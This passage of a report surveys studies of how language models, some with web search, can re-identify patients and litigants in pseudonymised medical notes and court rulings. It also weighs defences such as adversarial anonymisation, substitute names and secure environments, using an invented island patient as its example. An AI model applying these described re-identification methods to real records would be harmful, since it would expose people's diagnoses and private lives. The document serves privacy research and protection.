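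For somebody like her, the chance of a correct name probably depends more on whether a search returns such a page than on which model the attacker uses. If no such page exists, a better model may only produce a more convincing wrong answer.

The bigger gap in the evidence concerns insiders. Ethics approval barred d'Entremont and colleagues from trying to identify friends or relatives. They describe a test in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked its staff to find people in outputs from the 2021 census. The staff made 81 claims, 59 of them about family and friends, and 40 of the 81 were right. People evidently look for those they know, and they are often mistaken. A neighbour who suspects they know who Patient A is could now ask a model to check the guess against the web, but none of these studies measured how often the model would confirm a wrong guess.

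## What has been shown on medical notes and court records?

The published attacks on medical notes and court rulings have mostly succeeded less often than those on interviews and forum posts. They also used weaker attackers, since none let a model search the web.

### Scrubbed notes from a New York hospital

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients of NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York City. They used Philter, a popular program of the kind that US hospitals rely on to meet the Safe Harbor standard. They trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether they lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model predicted sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time. It did better than random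 guessing on all six facts, even when trained on only 1,000 notes.

To explain why this works, they imagine a note about a patient who is pregnant and loves dressage. The software has removed her date of birth and ZIP code, but the pregnancy shows she is an adult woman, and the hobby suggests she lives somewhere affluent. The text can still be linked to her through its medical content, because people's age, sex and neighbourhood affect which illnesses they get, and through incidental details such as hobbies. A hospital could delete the hobbies but, as with Patient A's letter, not the diagnosis.

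The team compared the two paths by testing how well the model could predict a patient's borough.

| What the model read | Score (AUC) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guess) | 50.0 |
| The diagnosis only | 58.6 |
| The scrubbed note | 78.4 |
| The full note | 82.8 |

AUC measures how well a model ranks people, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. If one patient lives in Brooklyn and another doesn't, a model with an AUC of 78 for Brooklyn residence will rate the Brooklyn patient as more likely to live there about 78% of the time.

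Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share, but the scores don't quite support this. If clinical notes seldom state a home address, scrubbing would lower the score very little, however well it protected patients. Some of the 78.4 may also come from identifiers that the software missed. For example, NYU Langone has three sites, and an abbreviation for the Brooklyn one would be a strong hint about where a patient lives.

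Software often misses local names of this sort. Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, tested several programs and language models on 100 notes from the cancer service at Texas Children's Hospital. The best model, working from the standard list of identifiers, missed 211 identifiers in the notes, of which 61 were local, mostly abbreviations of the hospital's name and the names of its buildings.

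### From six facts to one patient

Jiang and colleagues simulate an attacker who has a list of patients with everyone's true values for the six facts. For each note, the attacker keeps the people who match the model's predictions and picks one at random. If the attacker accepts more values for a fact, such as the two most likely boroughs, the group is more likely to include the right patient but is also larger.

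The team tried every combination of settings on about 17,000 patients. The best combination picked the right patient in about 58 cases, or 0.34% of the time. An attacker who always guessed the most common values would succeed no more than 0.0091% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues call their estimate conservative, which is only partly true. Few outsiders would have the hospital's full patient list, or thousands of its notes labelled with the correct answers. But the model had only 110 million parameters and could only sort notes into preset categories. A reasoning model might pick out a mention of a ferry accident and search for the victims' families. The attacker also matched patients on the six facts alone, without directly using the diagnosis or a hobby.

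An earlier attack at another New York institution did much better with models of similar size. In *DIRI*, Morris, Campion and colleagues (2024) trained a system to match masked notes about heart-failure patients to database entries that included address, date of birth and record number. After the best of three masking programs had removed everything it recognised, the system still matched 9% of notes to the right patient among several thousand.

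The 9% is probably high for ordinary notes, because the team chose notes that contained as many of the database items as possible, and any item the masking missed would have helped the system. But the system also failed to use some obvious clues. About half of the lightly masked notes that it matched to the wrong patient still contained something like an address, a record number or a birth date, which a human reader could have looked up.

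### Filling in the blanks

An attacker can also try to restore the masked words. In their first paper, Charpentier and Lison built a system that searches a collection of documents for passages related to a masked text and gives the best ones to a language model, which fills in one blank at a time. They tested it on Wikipedia biographies, rulings of the European Court of Human Rights, and 298 clinical notes about 85 invented patients. The table gives the share of blanks that a small model restored exactly.

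| What the attacker could read | Biographies | Court rulings | Clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the masked text | 6% | 1% | 18% |
| General background documents | 8% | 11% | 19% |
| Also the originals of the other texts | 10% | 14% | 42% |
| Also the original of the masked text | 80% | 66% | 91% |

In the bottom row, the attacker already has the unmasked document, so that result is mainly useful as an upper limit. The clinical notes in the row above are closer to Patient A's situation. Each invented patient had up to ten notes, and the attacker did twice as well when it had unmasked notes for comparison. So one unmasked letter from the clinic could help a reader fill in the blanks in Patient A's other letters.

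The background documents for the clinical notes included the patients' own structured records, but these hardly helped. Charpentier and Lison suggest that the system had trouble finding the relevant information in records of that format. A current model might well do better, so the 19% is weak evidence of safety.

Restoring masked words is also different from identifying the person. In another test, a program ranked the 127 people in the court cases by how well they fitted each masked ruling. The right person was in the top ten 28% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. Filling in the blanks using background documents raised this only to about 32%. For the clinical notes, the right patient was in the top ten of 85 for 57% of the masked texts before any blanks were filled in, but these notes were invented and may contain artificial patterns that made this easier.

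Their second paper tested whether a reasoning model would do better on the court rulings. Reasoning raised the share of all blanks restored from 49% to 57% when the attacker had the originals, but only from 14.5% to 15.3% with general background. It also took about 25 times as long.

Charpentier and Lison also varied the order in which the model filled in the blanks. A correct town may help it guess the court, while an early mistake can lead to more errors in the rest of the document. No single order was much better than the others, but running several and combining their answers in a vote weighted by the model's confidence improved the results. The model had only four billion parameters, and the team tested no other size.

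### One person in 7,673 Swiss rulings

*Anonymity at Risk* (Nyffenegger, Stürmer and Niklaus, 2023), the first study to test re-identification with language models on court decisions, found almost no risk. The researchers gave the models 7,673 rulings of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court and asked for the masked names. The court, which knows the names, checked the plausible answers. Two small models trained on legal texts found one person, and the others found nobody.

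The researchers tried GPT-4 on the 50 most promising rulings, and it kept replying that the person was not in the text. They suspected that OpenAI had trained it to protect privacy. If so, its failure is weak evidence about what it could have worked out.

The researchers then gave the models news articles to read. They first identified the people in seven rulings themselves by searching newspapers for details such as file numbers and prison sentences. They collected about 100 related articles for each ruling and added 1,000 unrelated ones. No single article was enough to identify anyone, but several together were. Without the articles, no model named any of the seven people. When a program retrieved the most relevant passages for it, GPT-4 named five, only one of them by full name. It missed the two people the researchers had found easiest to identify.

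Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate, and the researchers picked them because they knew the articles contained the answer. But the same model identified people in five of the cases when given the right newspaper articles, and in none without them. Nyffenegger and colleagues concluded that large-scale attacks would need considerable resources, and warned that this could change as developers connected models to search tools, which they have since done.

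### "Very safe" in Germany

*The Text Beside the Image*, a study led from Erlangen in Germany, reaches a much more reassuring conclusion about medical text. In an October 2026 newsletter about the study, lead author Andreas Maier writes that with enough detection programs, pseudonymising clinical text "has become very safe".

The team ran 13 programs over 400 German discharge letters from a cardiology collection and replaced anything that at least one program flagged as an identifier, except dates. Together, the programs missed one of 2,800 mentions of people's names, but they also flagged about 13% of the ordinary words. The team then tried three attacks.

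- Count how often each replacement name occurs and match it to a real name that is about equally common. This identified nobody.
- Compare the words around a person in one letter with the words around people in other letters. Without training, this identified nobody. With training, it was right for 0.7% of 138 attempts, about one person, which is what one would expect from guessing.
- Give a language model ten names and ask which one belongs in the text. It was right 8.5% of the time when the team had put in replacement names and 12% when it had put in placeholders, compared with 10% by chance.

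The attacker could not search the web, read a newspaper or ask a neighbour. A search would have been useless anyway, because the letters had come to the team without names and the team inserted made-up ones before testing whether the programs could find them. No outside source connects those names to the illnesses in the letters, and recognising the real patient would have counted as a failure.

Comparing words across letters also barely worked on the unaltered letters. That attack was right only 2.7% of the time, partly because more than half of the people appeared in a single letter and partly because discharge letters resemble one another. *The Text Beside the Image* acknowledges that the low figures after replacement are due more to these letters than to the protection.

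The test on company emails is more convincing because the same people appear repeatedly under their real names. Replacing names and other identifiers cut the success rate of the same attack from 72% to 0.9%, or 3.9% with training. The attack worked less often when the programs found more names, and Maier concludes that money is better spent on finding identifiers than on inventing cleverer replacements. That is sensible advice about names, but it would not protect Patient A if a letter says they teach at the island's only secondary school.

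Even the count of missed identifiers depends on what annotators thought to look for. Palacios and colleagues found 414 passages in the Texas notes that language models had removed but trained annotators had not marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged all of them to be identifiers. In records from an island, annotators might similarly overlook a boat's name or a family nickname.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

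Ford and colleagues, who reviewed the use of clinical text in UK research, know of no case in which someone re-identified or harmed a patient through shared UK health data. They also cite an earlier review that found only six published re-identification attacks on health data, none involving clinical text. Researchers carried out most of these attacks to show that re-identification was possible. Only one attack involved data de-identified to an existing standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of the people in the data.

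This record is encouraging, particularly for research inside secure environments, but it is less informative about records that leave them. An islander who recognises Patient A in a letter has no reason to report it, and Patient A may never find out. Ford and colleagues also cite an American study that found no re-identification or harm after leaks and hacks exposed more than 90 million health records. Most of those records came from hospitals' internal servers or emails, so many presumably still had names on them. If nobody can trace harm even from leaked records with names, the lack of reported harm from pseudonymised records isn't very reassuring.

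Re-identifications have also come to light outside experiments. A Canadian broadcaster matched a drug-reaction report to an obituary. Nyffenegger and colleagues report that, over about a decade, at least 18 people in Switzerland asked to change their names after the public had identified them as convicts. They link these identifications to careless media coverage.

Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it as real among the replacement names, and that the attacker can access the text. All three are small in a secure environment, so the product is close to zero. But the formula covers only missed identifiers, so it gives a risk of exactly zero for a letter with every name removed, even if the letter mentions a ferry accident or a school. The review relies on the secure environment to protect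 those details.

### Why the results disagree

The studies set their attackers different tasks and gave them different materials.

| Study | What the attacker had | What counted as success | Success rate | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Patient list with six facts | Picking the right patient | 0.34% | 0.0091% |
| Morris and colleagues | Database with addresses and birth dates | Picking the right patient | 9% | Under 0.1% |
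| Charpentier and Lison, rulings | 127 names, background documents | Right name in the top ten | 32% | 8% |
| Nyffenegger and colleagues | Selected newspaper articles | At least part of the name | 5 of 7 | Near zero |
| *The Text Beside the Image*, letters | Ten names | Picking the right name | 8.5% to 12% | 10% |

How a study defines success can change its result tenfold. If Jiang and colleagues' attacker could submit ten names per note, as in the test on court rulings, the success rate would rise from 0.34% to about 3.4% with no improvement in the model.

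The documents available to the attacker matter even more. In both the Swiss and European court experiments, re-identification rose sharply when the attacker had documents about the right people, whereas the German letters could not be connected to any such documents. Before applying one of these results, a custodian should therefore ask what somebody could find out about the people in its own records.

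Studies of masking software often do not assess the risk of re-identification that remains after masking. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* compared how well programs redacted identifiers in notes from one UK hospital group. It did not evaluate the remaining risk, which also depends on how unusual the rest of the text is.

Population size is easy to overlook because a percentage seems to carry over from one place to another. Jiang and colleagues apply their 0.34% to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and arrive at more than 800,000 exposed people. Suppose instead that an attacker has one list of N people, that a share s of them match the model's predictions, and that the right patient is among these with probability P. The group then contains sN people, so a random pick is right with probability

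P / (sN).

Doubling the length of the list halves the success rate. Across N records, the expected number of correct picks is N × P/(sN) = P/s, which doesn't depend on N at all. An attack that finds 58 people on a list of 17,000 would also find about 58 on a list of 278 million. The figure of 800,000 is plausible only if the attacker can first narrow each record to a list of roughly 17,000, for instance by knowing which hospital it came from. (Attackers often will know that.)

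The same reasoning suggests a higher risk in small places. If the same weak model found 58 people from a list of 4,000 islanders, its success rate would be about 1.4%, four times the New York figure. The true rate might be lower, since an attacker couldn't use boroughs to tell islanders apart. But an attacker who also used the patient's job or diagnosis would do far better.

### The missing test

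None of these experiments used records from a rural, island or Indigenous community, or from a group of patients with a rare disease. No test of a language model on such records was found, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from studies that did not use language models, such as the matching of news stories to hospital records in Maine and Vermont, and the study of 80 Americans with rare diseases.

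*K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to estimate how quickly patients lose anonymity. In the simulation, a doctor asks a chatbot for advice and reveals one more detail about a patient at each step. None of the 11 possible details, which included decade of age, main diagnosis and main medication, was a direct identifier. After each step, the team counted how many of 133,262 synthetic patients matched all the details revealed so far.

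By the end, 80% of patients were in a group of fewer than five, and 65% were unique. Patients who ended up in these small groups typically did so after seven details, or after four if the doctor mentioned the rarest ones first. An island of 4,000 has about one thirty-third as many people as the simulation. A description that fits 33 people in the simulation would fit about one islander, so fewer details would be enough.

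Weatherhead and colleagues used synthetic patients because publishing such statistics about a real hospital could help someone attack its data. The problem would be worse on an island, where reporting that a model had identified three of the clinic's patients might set people guessing which three. Researchers could avoid this by inventing an island with residents, a school website and a local newspaper, though what the neighbours know about each other would be harder to invent. They could then vary the population size to see how a search-enabled agent's success rate changes.

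## Which ways of editing or restricting records lower the risk?

The clinic can edit Patient A's letter before sharing it, or control who reads it and with what tools. Editing alone is unlikely to be enough. Wen and Li found no edit that prevented every re-identification in their interviews. They also warn that cutting even a short phrase can remove information the reader needs.

Suppose the original letter said, "Karin's brother Nils died in the 2019 ferry accident." The clinic could edit this in six ways.

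| Method | Edited sentence | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Patient A's brother, Person B, died in the 2019 ferry accident. | Little, but any name the clinic misses stands out |
| Substitute names | Ruth's brother Paul died in the 2019 ferry accident. | There may be a real Ruth on the island |
| Coarser details | Patient A lost a close relative some years ago. | How he died, and when |
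| Deletion | (Nothing) | The reason she isn't sleeping |
| False details | Patient A's father died in a car crash in 2016. | Nobody can trust the family history |
| Full rewriting | Patient A has slept badly since a bereavement. | The doctor's own words, and perhaps some accuracy |

Placeholders and substitute names leave the accident in, so a reader can still look it up.

### What substitute names can hide

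Software that replaces names usually misses a few. *De-identification of child protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* (2026) describes a program that caught 12,202 identifiers in 100 Australian reports and missed 644, about six per report. Most of the missed identifiers were names. A missed name, such as "Karin", is obviously real when every other mention of that person says "Patient A".

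Replacing identifiers with realistic substitutes makes any that the software missed harder to spot, an approach known as hiding in plain sight. If a letter mentions a Ruth, a Paul and a Karin, the reader can't easily tell which name the software missed. Ford and colleagues cite two studies in which even clinicians looking at their own records found this nearly impossible.

Software may be better than clinicians at spotting real identifiers left among the substitutes. Osborne, Trotter and colleagues (2025), in *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers*, warn that a machine-learning attack could expose about two-thirds of the identifiers that de-identification misses. They also point out that the usual practice of giving each person one substitute throughout can reveal a missed name. If the patient is "Ruth" nine times and "Karin" once, Karin is probably her real name.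 Their program picks a new substitute about half the time. In their simulations, when de-identification software missed 1 identifier in 1,000, this cut the share of documents that exposed a real one from 27.1% to 0.1%. Modern text-analysis software handled the changing names well, but a doctor might be unsure how many patients a letter describes.

Good substitute names are harder to choose for small places. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* (2023) reports that Stanford's software matched a substitute name to the patient's gender but not to their ethnicity. If the clinic's software drew on a national list in the same way, any islander would notice an old island surname that it missed. Local substitutes would blend in better, but on an island of 4,000 a believable local name probably belongs to somebody, and readers could mistake the record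 for that person's. Farrow, Wilde and colleagues (2022), in *Use of “Hidden in Plain Sight” de-identification methodology in electronic healthcare data*, judged the risk of such misidentification minimal in Scottish data, which covers a much larger population.

Substitutes are also useful when someone wants a chatbot's help with a record. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that swaps in false names and numbers on the user's own computer, sends the edited question to the chatbot, and restores the real values in the answer. The edited questions scored 95% on an automated measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 82% for placeholders. A model that tried to recover the original names and numbers from 100 edited questions recovered none, but the test did not measure whether it could work out who the user was from the rest of the question.

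In an older experiment that Osborne and colleagues describe, GPT-3 identified the celebrity in 73% of short descriptions. When the researchers substituted other names, it identified none at first, but 69% after they reworded their request. The substitution had hidden the names but left the life stories unchanged. Osborne and colleagues' own program can't replace a phrase such as "governor's wife" or the details of an unusual accident.

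### Rewriting Patient A's record

To protect Patient A from a reader who knows about the ferry accident, the clinic has to change the story. It might begin by making the most searchable details coarser:

> Patient A is a woman in her forties who lives in a rural area. She has a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000. She works in education. She lost a close relative some years ago.

| First-stage edit | Clue it removes | Research question it spoils |
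|---|---|---|
| "An island of 4,000 people" becomes "a rural area" | The short list of possible patients | Do islanders wait longer to see a specialist? |
| "Teaches at the island's only secondary school" becomes "works in education" | The school's staff page | Can teachers with the condition manage a full timetable? |
| "Her brother died in a ferry accident in 2019" becomes "lost a close relative some years ago" | The newspaper report and her brother's surname | How long do people grieve after a public disaster? |

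If 10 million people live in the country's rural areas, about 310 of them are women in their forties with the condition. If one in 30 works in education, about ten women fit, and a stranger would have no list of them. But a reader who knows that the record came from the island's clinic can put the island back. Patient A then has an 88% chance of being the only match on her diagnosis, sex and age alone, as before. The clinic would have to hide where the record came from as well, or go further:

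> Patient A is an adult with a long-term condition.

| Second-stage edit | Clue it removes | Research question it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| The rare condition becomes "a long-term condition" | Patient groups and fundraising pages | Anything about that condition |
| "Woman in her forties" becomes "adult" | Her sex and age, which together rule out about 15 people in 16 | Does the condition affect women differently in midlife? |
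| Delete her work | Staff lists at every school | How many patients stay in work? |
| Delete the bereavement | Obituaries | Does grief make the symptoms worse? |

If a quarter of the islanders are adults with a long-term condition, about a thousand people match this version of the record. The clinic could safely show it to almost anyone, but few people would find it useful.

A better approach is to prepare a different version of the records for each study. Researchers who study the condition need the diagnosis but probably not the island, while a health planner may need the island but not the diagnosis. The clinic should give Patient A a different label in each version, so that nobody can easily link the versions.

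Some record holders leave out patients whose records are hard to anonymise. For *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (2025), German doctors removed names, surgery dates and hospital names from 20 summaries before the researchers gave them to ChatGPT. They also excluded any summary that mentioned a rare disease. That exclusion would have protected Patient A, but it meant the study couldn't show how well ChatGPT explains a rare disease to someone who has one.

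*Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* (2026) describes a Japanese project that releases only content it considers both non-identifying and necessary for the analysis, whereas the usual approach is to look for details to remove. This suits letters, but someone has to decide what the analysis needs before seeing what the letters contain.

Replacing details with false ones seems to preserve more of the record, but it is risky in medicine. If the clinic changed a brother's death to a father's, a geneticist might misread the family history. Shifting dates is a milder version. *SHIELD* (2026), a set of real clinical notes, shifts all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, between 3 and 90, which keeps the intervals between events correct. This would do little to protect Patient A, because people would still recognise the ferry accident if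 the letter dated it two months late. Anyone who looked up the accident's true date could also calculate the shift and correct every other date in her notes.

### What the software looks for

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that finds and masks personal information. It looks for eight categories: private people, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It found 98% of the personal information in a standard test and is small enough to run on the user's own computer.

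None of Privacy Filter's eight categories covers a diagnosis, a job or a family event. In Patient A's pseudonymised record, it would probably mask "2019" at most. OpenAI says the tool "is not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical and legal records. The problem was already known in 2010, when *Preparing raw clinical data for publication*, guidance for medical journals, listed rare diseases, occupation, place of birth and place of treatment as indirect identifiers.

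In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much this sort of gap matters. They generated 100 medical conversations, meetings and chatbot sessions about invented people with realistic American demographics, ran them through a range of anonymisation tools, and had GPT-4.1 infer personal details from the edited texts. A tool failed on a text if the model recovered a direct identifier, or enough other details to have better than a one-in-five chance of picking the right person from the US population. When the texts stated details plainly, the tools failed on 44% of them on average. When the texts only implied the details, the tools hardly helped, lowering GPT-4.1's success rate from 32% to 28%.

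Even these results understate the risk on an island. Someone who shares a description with five other Americans passes the test, but a reader who knows which clinic wrote the letter can rule out the five who live elsewhere.

Language models can look for unusual details as well as names. In Edinburgh, Falis, Gruber and colleagues (2025) asked a model to flag details that might make a patient identifiable (*Evaluating LLMs' Potential to Identify Rare Patient Identifiers in Patient Health Records*). The model showed some potential, but many of the passages it flagged were false alarms or posed no real risk. That would be manageable for a clinic with a few hundred letters but not for a hospital with a million. False alarms are also hard to avoid because a detail that is harmless in a city, such as "drives a red van", may identify someone on an island. An islander would be the best person to check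 the flagged passages, but might recognise the patient while doing so.

### Adversarial anonymisation

Instead of working from a fixed list of words to remove, an editor can ask a model what it is able to guess and then remove whatever gave the answer away. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, call this adversarial anonymisation. It works in rounds:

1. One model reads the text and guesses facts about the person, such as where they live, and explains which words led to each guess.
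2. Another model receives the guesses and the reasoning, and rewrites only the revealing parts.
3. The first model tries again on the new version, without seeing the old one.
4. The loop stops when the first model can no longer guess any of the chosen facts, or after a set number of rounds.

From Patient A's letter, the first model might identify the island using its population, its single school and the accident. After the second model blurs these details, the first might still guess that the place is an island because the patient missed an appointment when the boat didn't run. The second model then replaces the mention of the boat with "because of transport problems". In the third round, a dialect word for pain might still suggest the region, and so on.

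The original experiments used 426 Reddit profiles and GPT-4, then a leading model. GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the recorded facts correctly from the unedited text, and 66.3% after a commercial masking tool had edited it. Its accuracy was 45.3% after three rounds of adversarial anonymisation and 41.6% after five. When GPT-4 was repeatedly asked to anonymise the text without seeing any guesses, it did worse after five rounds than the full method did after two.

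The method was best at removing precise places. After three rounds, GPT-4 could name the right city only 1.3% of the time but the right country 46% of the time. That is encouraging for people in small places, unless the reader already knows where the record came from. Some guesses were also still correct even though the text held no evidence for them. For example, a model will guess that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman, and an editor can't prevent that without changing what the text is about.

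The loop still needs a list of facts to guess, and Krčo and colleagues found that its success depended heavily on that list.

| List given to the loop | Failures, details stated plainly | Failures, details only implied |
|---|---|---|
| Every kind of detail in the test | 2% | 18% |
| Five of those kinds, chosen at random | 44% | 22% |
| The standard list from a masking tool | 56% | 26% |
| No editing | 100% | 32% |

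The original loop looks for the eight facts, such as age and location, that the same team recorded in its earlier Reddit study. These don't include a rare diagnosis or a brother's death.

### Tests against models with web search

Li and colleagues found that simple masking left many of 53 Anthropic interviews identifiable. They then developed AURA, a method that makes a new list of identifying details for each text. A model with web search first reads the interview and expands the usual eight details with any others that could lead to the person. The guess-and-edit loop then runs on the longer list. AURA blanks out the passages the loop changes, and a model writes several sets of replacements. AURA chooses the set that reveals least, and breaks ties in favour of the one that keeps more useful content.

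Li and colleagues gave the edited interviews to three models with web search. The table shows the range of results across the models and how much useful information each editing method kept.

| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names and other listed identifiers | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, with detailed instructions on what to change and keep | 23 to 33 | 97% |
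| One rewrite, with minimal instructions | 11 to 18 | 87% |
| The original guess-and-edit loop | 10 to 12 | 66% |
| AURA, with a list made for each interview | 0 to 7 | 69% to 76% |
| Replacing words at random, strongest setting | 0 | 0% |

More people were identified from records the model edited under detailed instructions than under minimal ones, presumably because the detailed instructions told it what to preserve. Asking a chatbot to "anonymise this but keep everything important" may have a similar result.

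AURA's result is the best evidence so far that editing can protect records against a search-enabled agent, but it comes from only 53 interviews and three attackers. Li and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and warn that stronger models may find clues that these three missed. When people compared a sample of rewrites with the originals, they judged 87% faithful. Having 13% unfaithful might be acceptable in an interview study but would be worrying in medical records.

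The useful information in the interviews was also unusually easy to separate from the identifying details. AURA kept about 95% to 98% of what interviewees said about their work with AI, but a smaller share of the facts about who they were. Patient A's diagnosis, by contrast, is both useful and identifying. AURA also starts by giving the unedited text to a model with web search, which the clinic wants to avoid.

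Any method that rewrites text can also introduce errors. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* found that the best tool came close to clinicians at removing listed identifiers from UK hospital records, but some small language models deleted diagnoses, and one invented an injury and a follow-up appointment. Those models are now old, and AURA did well with newer ones that a hospital could run itself. Masking is still easier to check, because readers can see where text was removed but can't tell from the text that an injury was invented.

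### Protecting everyone in the record

Most tests of masking software count words. If a ruling contains 100 identifying words and the software masks 99, it scores 99%. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead measures what a model can still infer about each person in a document. Its collective score is the share of all the facts in the document that the model can no longer infer. Its individual score is that share calculated for each person, then averaged.

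Suppose the clinic's letter reveals eight facts about Patient A and two about her sister. After editing, a model can still infer two of the facts about Patient A and both facts about her sister.

Collective score: 1 − 4/10 = 60%

Individual score: (75% + 0%) / 2 = 37.5%

The individual score is lower because the editing did nothing for the sister.

One masking program fully hid 99.7% of the direct identifiers in 144 human-rights rulings, each involving about four people. Its collective score was only 33%, so a model could still infer about two-thirds of the facts. This doesn't mean it could name two-thirds of the people, because both scores give a person's sex as much weight as their passport number, and a judge's sex is rarely secret.

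Adversarial anonymisation did badly on the same rulings when it tried to protect only the applicant, the person who brought the case. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the editor, it protected 47% of the facts about applicants and 36% of the facts about everyone. A prompt asking GPT-4.1 to redact listed details about anyone in the document protected 67%. On short online posts, where people's stories are more closely connected, adversarial anonymisation worked better, protecting up to 87%. So before editing a letter about Patient A, the clinic should list everyone in it, including her late brother and the sister who may share her condition.

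### Controlling who reads it, and with what

In the UK, the usual way to share clinical text for research is to keep it inside a secure research environment. Ford and colleagues compare this to a reference library, where people come to read the books, as opposed to a lending library that lets them take books home. The environments follow the Five Safes, which, according to *The Five Safes Framework*, the Office for National Statistics and other data providers developed in the 2010s. The UK Data Service's *what is the five safes framework* defines them roughly as follows:

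- Safe data: the holder has treated the data to protect confidentiality.
- Safe projects: the data's owner has approved the research as being for the public good.
- Safe people: the researchers have training and authorisation.
- Safe settings: the system prevents unauthorised use.
- Safe outputs: staff screen the results before they leave.

A clinic or school without such an environment can still restrict how people use a model with its records, and each restriction stops a different attacker.

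| Restriction | Who it stops | Who can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure research environment | Strangers, and researchers who want to match the text to an outside list | An approved researcher who recognises somebody |
| Model on the clinic's own computers | The model's provider, and anyone who hacks the provider | Anyone the clinic allows to use the model |
| Web search switched off | An agent that would look up the school and the accident | A user who opens a browser |
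| No staff list in the same session | A model that would match the record to a name on the list | A user who knows the staff |
| Totals only | Anyone who needs the story to recognise her | A reader who can subtract one small total from another |

*TIDE 2.0* (2026) points out that cloud services for removing identifiers must first receive the unedited clinical text, which takes it outside the hospital. Running a model locally avoids this, but the model can still infer who a letter describes.

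Switching off web search is probably the most useful restriction for somebody like Patient A, whom a model is unlikely to know from training. It has little effect on summarising a letter, but it makes the model less useful to a doctor who wants the latest research on a rare disease. The doctor could ask about the disease in a separate session, without the letter.

Separate sessions would also help the school's office manager, who has both a health report and a staff list and wants to arrange cover. A model can extract the dates of absence from the report in one session and draw up a timetable from the dates and the staff list in another, so neither session contains both the diagnosis and the names.

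Releasing only totals removes each person's story altogether. In *OpenSAFELY*, a British system for analysing health records that takes this approach, researchers must also apply disclosure controls to their results, and trained staff check them before release, according to OpenSAFELY's *Releasing research outputs from the Level 4 server*. But totals can't replace a description of one unusual patient, and in a small place even the totals may have to be withheld.

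### The reader who already knows her

Suppose one of the approved researchers grew up on the island and went to school with a man who died in the ferry accident. She has passed her training, and her project is worthwhile. If she reads about a teacher whose brother died in the accident, blocking searches, staff lists and outside datasets doesn't stop her from recognising Patient A, because she already knew the brother.

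*Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* (2026) suggests asking what a publication makes possible that wasn't possible before. Here, the researcher learns an acquaintance's diagnosis.

Editing a record protects against people who know the patient only if it removes the details they would recognise, which may be most of the record. *Adherence with reporting of ethical standards in COVID-19 human studies* (2021) found published case reports that named no patients but described their work and travel in enough detail for acquaintances to identify them. The review noted that studies that published only totals avoided this problem.

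If someone has to read the full text, the clinic can at least choose a reader who is unlikely to know the patient. The approval process that Ford and colleagues describe covers the project and the researcher's training and employer. A custodian of island records could also ask whether the researcher has ever lived on the island and, if so, send the letters to someone on the mainland instead.

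## When does the law treat a pseudonymised record as personal data?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers personal data, which means information about an identified or identifiable person. If Patient A's letter is personal data, anyone who uses it needs a legal basis, must keep it secure and normally has to tell her. The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data, so it doesn't stop them from publishing the letter if it is anonymous. US health law makes a similar distinction but includes a checklist for classifying records.

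### "Means reasonably likely to be used"

Article 4(5) of the GDPR defines pseudonymisation more strictly than everyday usage does. The law firm Lewis Silkin summarises the definition in *Pseudonymisation* (2025) as changing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without extra information, which the holder must keep separately and protect. The clinic's list of names is extra information of this kind. The newspaper's report of the ferry accident isn't, because the clinic can't control who sees it. On a strict reading, Patient A's letter may not count as pseudonymised, since an islander can attribute it to her without the list.

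Under Recital 26, a passage in the GDPR's preamble that guides its interpretation, a person is identifiable if the holder of the record or someone else could identify them by "means reasonably likely to be used". The assessment has to consider the cost and time identification would take, the technology available and how that technology is developing.

The EDPB explains each part of this test in its July 2026 draft on anonymisation. Identifying someone involves distinguishing them from other people in a given context so that they can be treated differently, and it doesn't require a name. The "means" can range from reading a document or searching the web to running a complex analysis, and they include whatever the holder could hire someone else to do.

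For a pseudonymised record not to count as personal data, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though it doesn't have to be zero. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) accepts three reasons for considering it insignificant: identification is impossible, it would take disproportionate time, money and labour, or the law forbids it. The draft cautions against adding lack of motive as a fourth, because motives change and people sometimes identify a person by accident. So the clinic can't rely on researchers having no interest in who Patient A is.

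Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it, so one patient can make the whole dataset personal data. Suppose a mainland hospital edits 10,000 letters well enough to protect every patient except Patient A. Unless it separates her letter from the others, it must treat the entire set as personal data.

### The bank, the consultants and the codes

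In September 2025, the CJEU settled much of the uncertainty about whether a coded record is personal data for someone without the key (*EDPS v SRB*).

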